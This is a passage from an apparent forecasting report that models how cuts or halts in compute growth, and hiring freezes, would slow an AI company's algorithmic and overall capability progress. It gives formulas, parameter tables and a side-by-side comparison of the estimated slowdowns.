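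The 2026 calculation instead treats capability, C, as a stock. Each year's training adds to it, and better algorithms raise the value only of training done from then on. If W is the number of training operations a year, the growth rate of capability is:

r = W × A / C

When W falls tenfold, r, the growth rate of capability (C), also falls tenfold at first. Algorithmic efficiency (A) then grows faster than C, so r rises until it equals g_A, the growth rate of A, and stays there.

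Now compare the two companies when they reach the same capability, each with r equal to g_A. Let N be the number of times slower the company with the cut is progressing, and s the number of times better its algorithms are. It has a tenth of the training operations, so the formula for r gives:

1/N = s / 10, or s = 10 / N

The growth equation gives a second relationship. The cut reduces research effort by a factor of M, and better algorithms make further improvements harder to find by a factor of s^β:

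N = M × s^β

Replacing s with 10/N and solving for N gives:

N = M^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

If M is 4 and β is 1, N is √4 × √10, or about 6.3. In that case, the company with less compute needs algorithms 1.6 times as good as the other company's to reach the same capability. N is close to M when β is close to zero, and approaches 10 as β becomes very large.

| Fall in research effort (M) | N with a β of 0.5 | N with a β of 1 | N with a β of 2 |
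|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (experiments only, exponent 0.4) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 4 (exponent 0.6) | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 5.6 (fully automated research, exponent 0.75) | 6.8 | 7.5 | 8.3 |

Smaller training runs account for much of the slowdown. Even if the cut left research effort unchanged (M = 1), progress would be 3.2 times slower at β = 1.

Most of the uncertainty in the sixfold estimate comes from uncertainty about the current pace of algorithmic progress. For a given growth in research effort, faster progress implies a lower β. With the growth rates and exponents from the halt calculation, threefold progress a year implies a β of 0.55, and tenfold progress implies 0.26. If M is 4, the slowdowns are 5.5-fold and 4.8-fold, respectively. The next most important input is the exponent for experiment compute, which comes from a poll of AI researchers.

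The timing of a cut in compute matters less than the timing of a halt. With median parameters, N is between 5.2 and about 6 at almost any level of capability, and it is about 5 if the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder. The true slowdown may be somewhat larger, because the calculation treats training as one continuous run. Developers sometimes start again from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the compute.

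Whether compute growth resumes matters more than any of these parameters. If the company lost 90% of its compute once and the remainder then tripled every year, progress would eventually return to its usual pace, about two years behind schedule.

### A hiring freeze

None of these forecasts estimates the effect of a hiring freeze alone, but their inputs imply that it would slow progress far less than a halt in compute growth would. In the AI Futures Project's calculation, labour supplies about 30 per cent of the growth in research effort. If staff numbers stopped growing but compute continued to grow, algorithmic progress would average 90 per cent of its usual pace over two years and 83 per cent over five. Since training compute would keep growing too, overall progress that normally takes three years would take only about three months longer.

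The formula that includes staff, in Whitfill and colleagues' appendix, leads to a similar conclusion. If compute grows 3.8-fold a year and staff would otherwise grow 1.6-fold, a hiring freeze eventually slows growth in the time horizon by 6 per cent when compute has a weight of 0.67, and by 15 per cent when staff have that weight. The choice of weights matters more for algorithmic progress by itself, which slows by 15 and 42 per cent respectively.

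Researchers' preferences provide a rough check. According to Tadepalli, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute or 40 per cent of its headcount. If those losses are equally bad, a small percentage loss of compute slows progress about 1.4 times as much as the same percentage loss of people. If the exponent for compute is 0.45, the exponent for headcount would be about 0.31, and losing half the staff would slow algorithmic progress by about 20 per cent.

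Tadepalli's own calculations imply a slightly lower exponent for headcount, about 0.27. All these figures treat researchers as interchangeable.

### The estimates side by side

The next table compares every limit with a company whose compute and staff keep growing as usual. The published sixfold figure for cuts uses a halt as its baseline, so the table multiplies the slowdown from each cut by the slowdown from a halt. A halt slows progress by a factor of 4 if it begins about three years before the Automated Coder, and by a factor of 3 if it begins after that milestone. The products are rough because the estimates for the halt and the cut come from different versions of the AI Futures Model. The fivefold cuts use the formula for N with 5 in place of 10 and a β of 1.

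| Limit | Algorithmic progress on the first day | Overall progress over the following years | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth halves | Unchanged | 2 times slower | Experiment compute is the only research input |
| Compute growth stops three years before the Automated Coder | Unchanged | 4 times slower | Training compute supplies half of overall progress, and AI labour adds little |
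| Compute growth stops about a year before the Automated Coder | Unchanged | Just under 2 times slower | AI systems already do much of the coding |
| Compute growth stops at the Automated Coder (Gan) | Unchanged | 1.8 times slower | Larger training runs bring no separate benefit |
| Hiring stops, compute keeps growing | Unchanged | About 1.1 times slower | New staff are no better or worse than existing staff |
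| Fivefold cut with human researchers, then no growth | 2 times slower | About 13 times slower | Final training shrinks as much as research |
| Fivefold cut with automated research, then no growth | 3.5 times slower | About 13 times slower | Fewer chips mean fewer AI researchers, but not worse ones |
| Tenfold cut, then no growth | About 4 times slower | About 20 times slower | The company never regains any compute |
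| Tenfold cut, then compute triples every year | About 4 times slower | Usual pace in the end, about 2 years late | The company can buy chips as easily as before |
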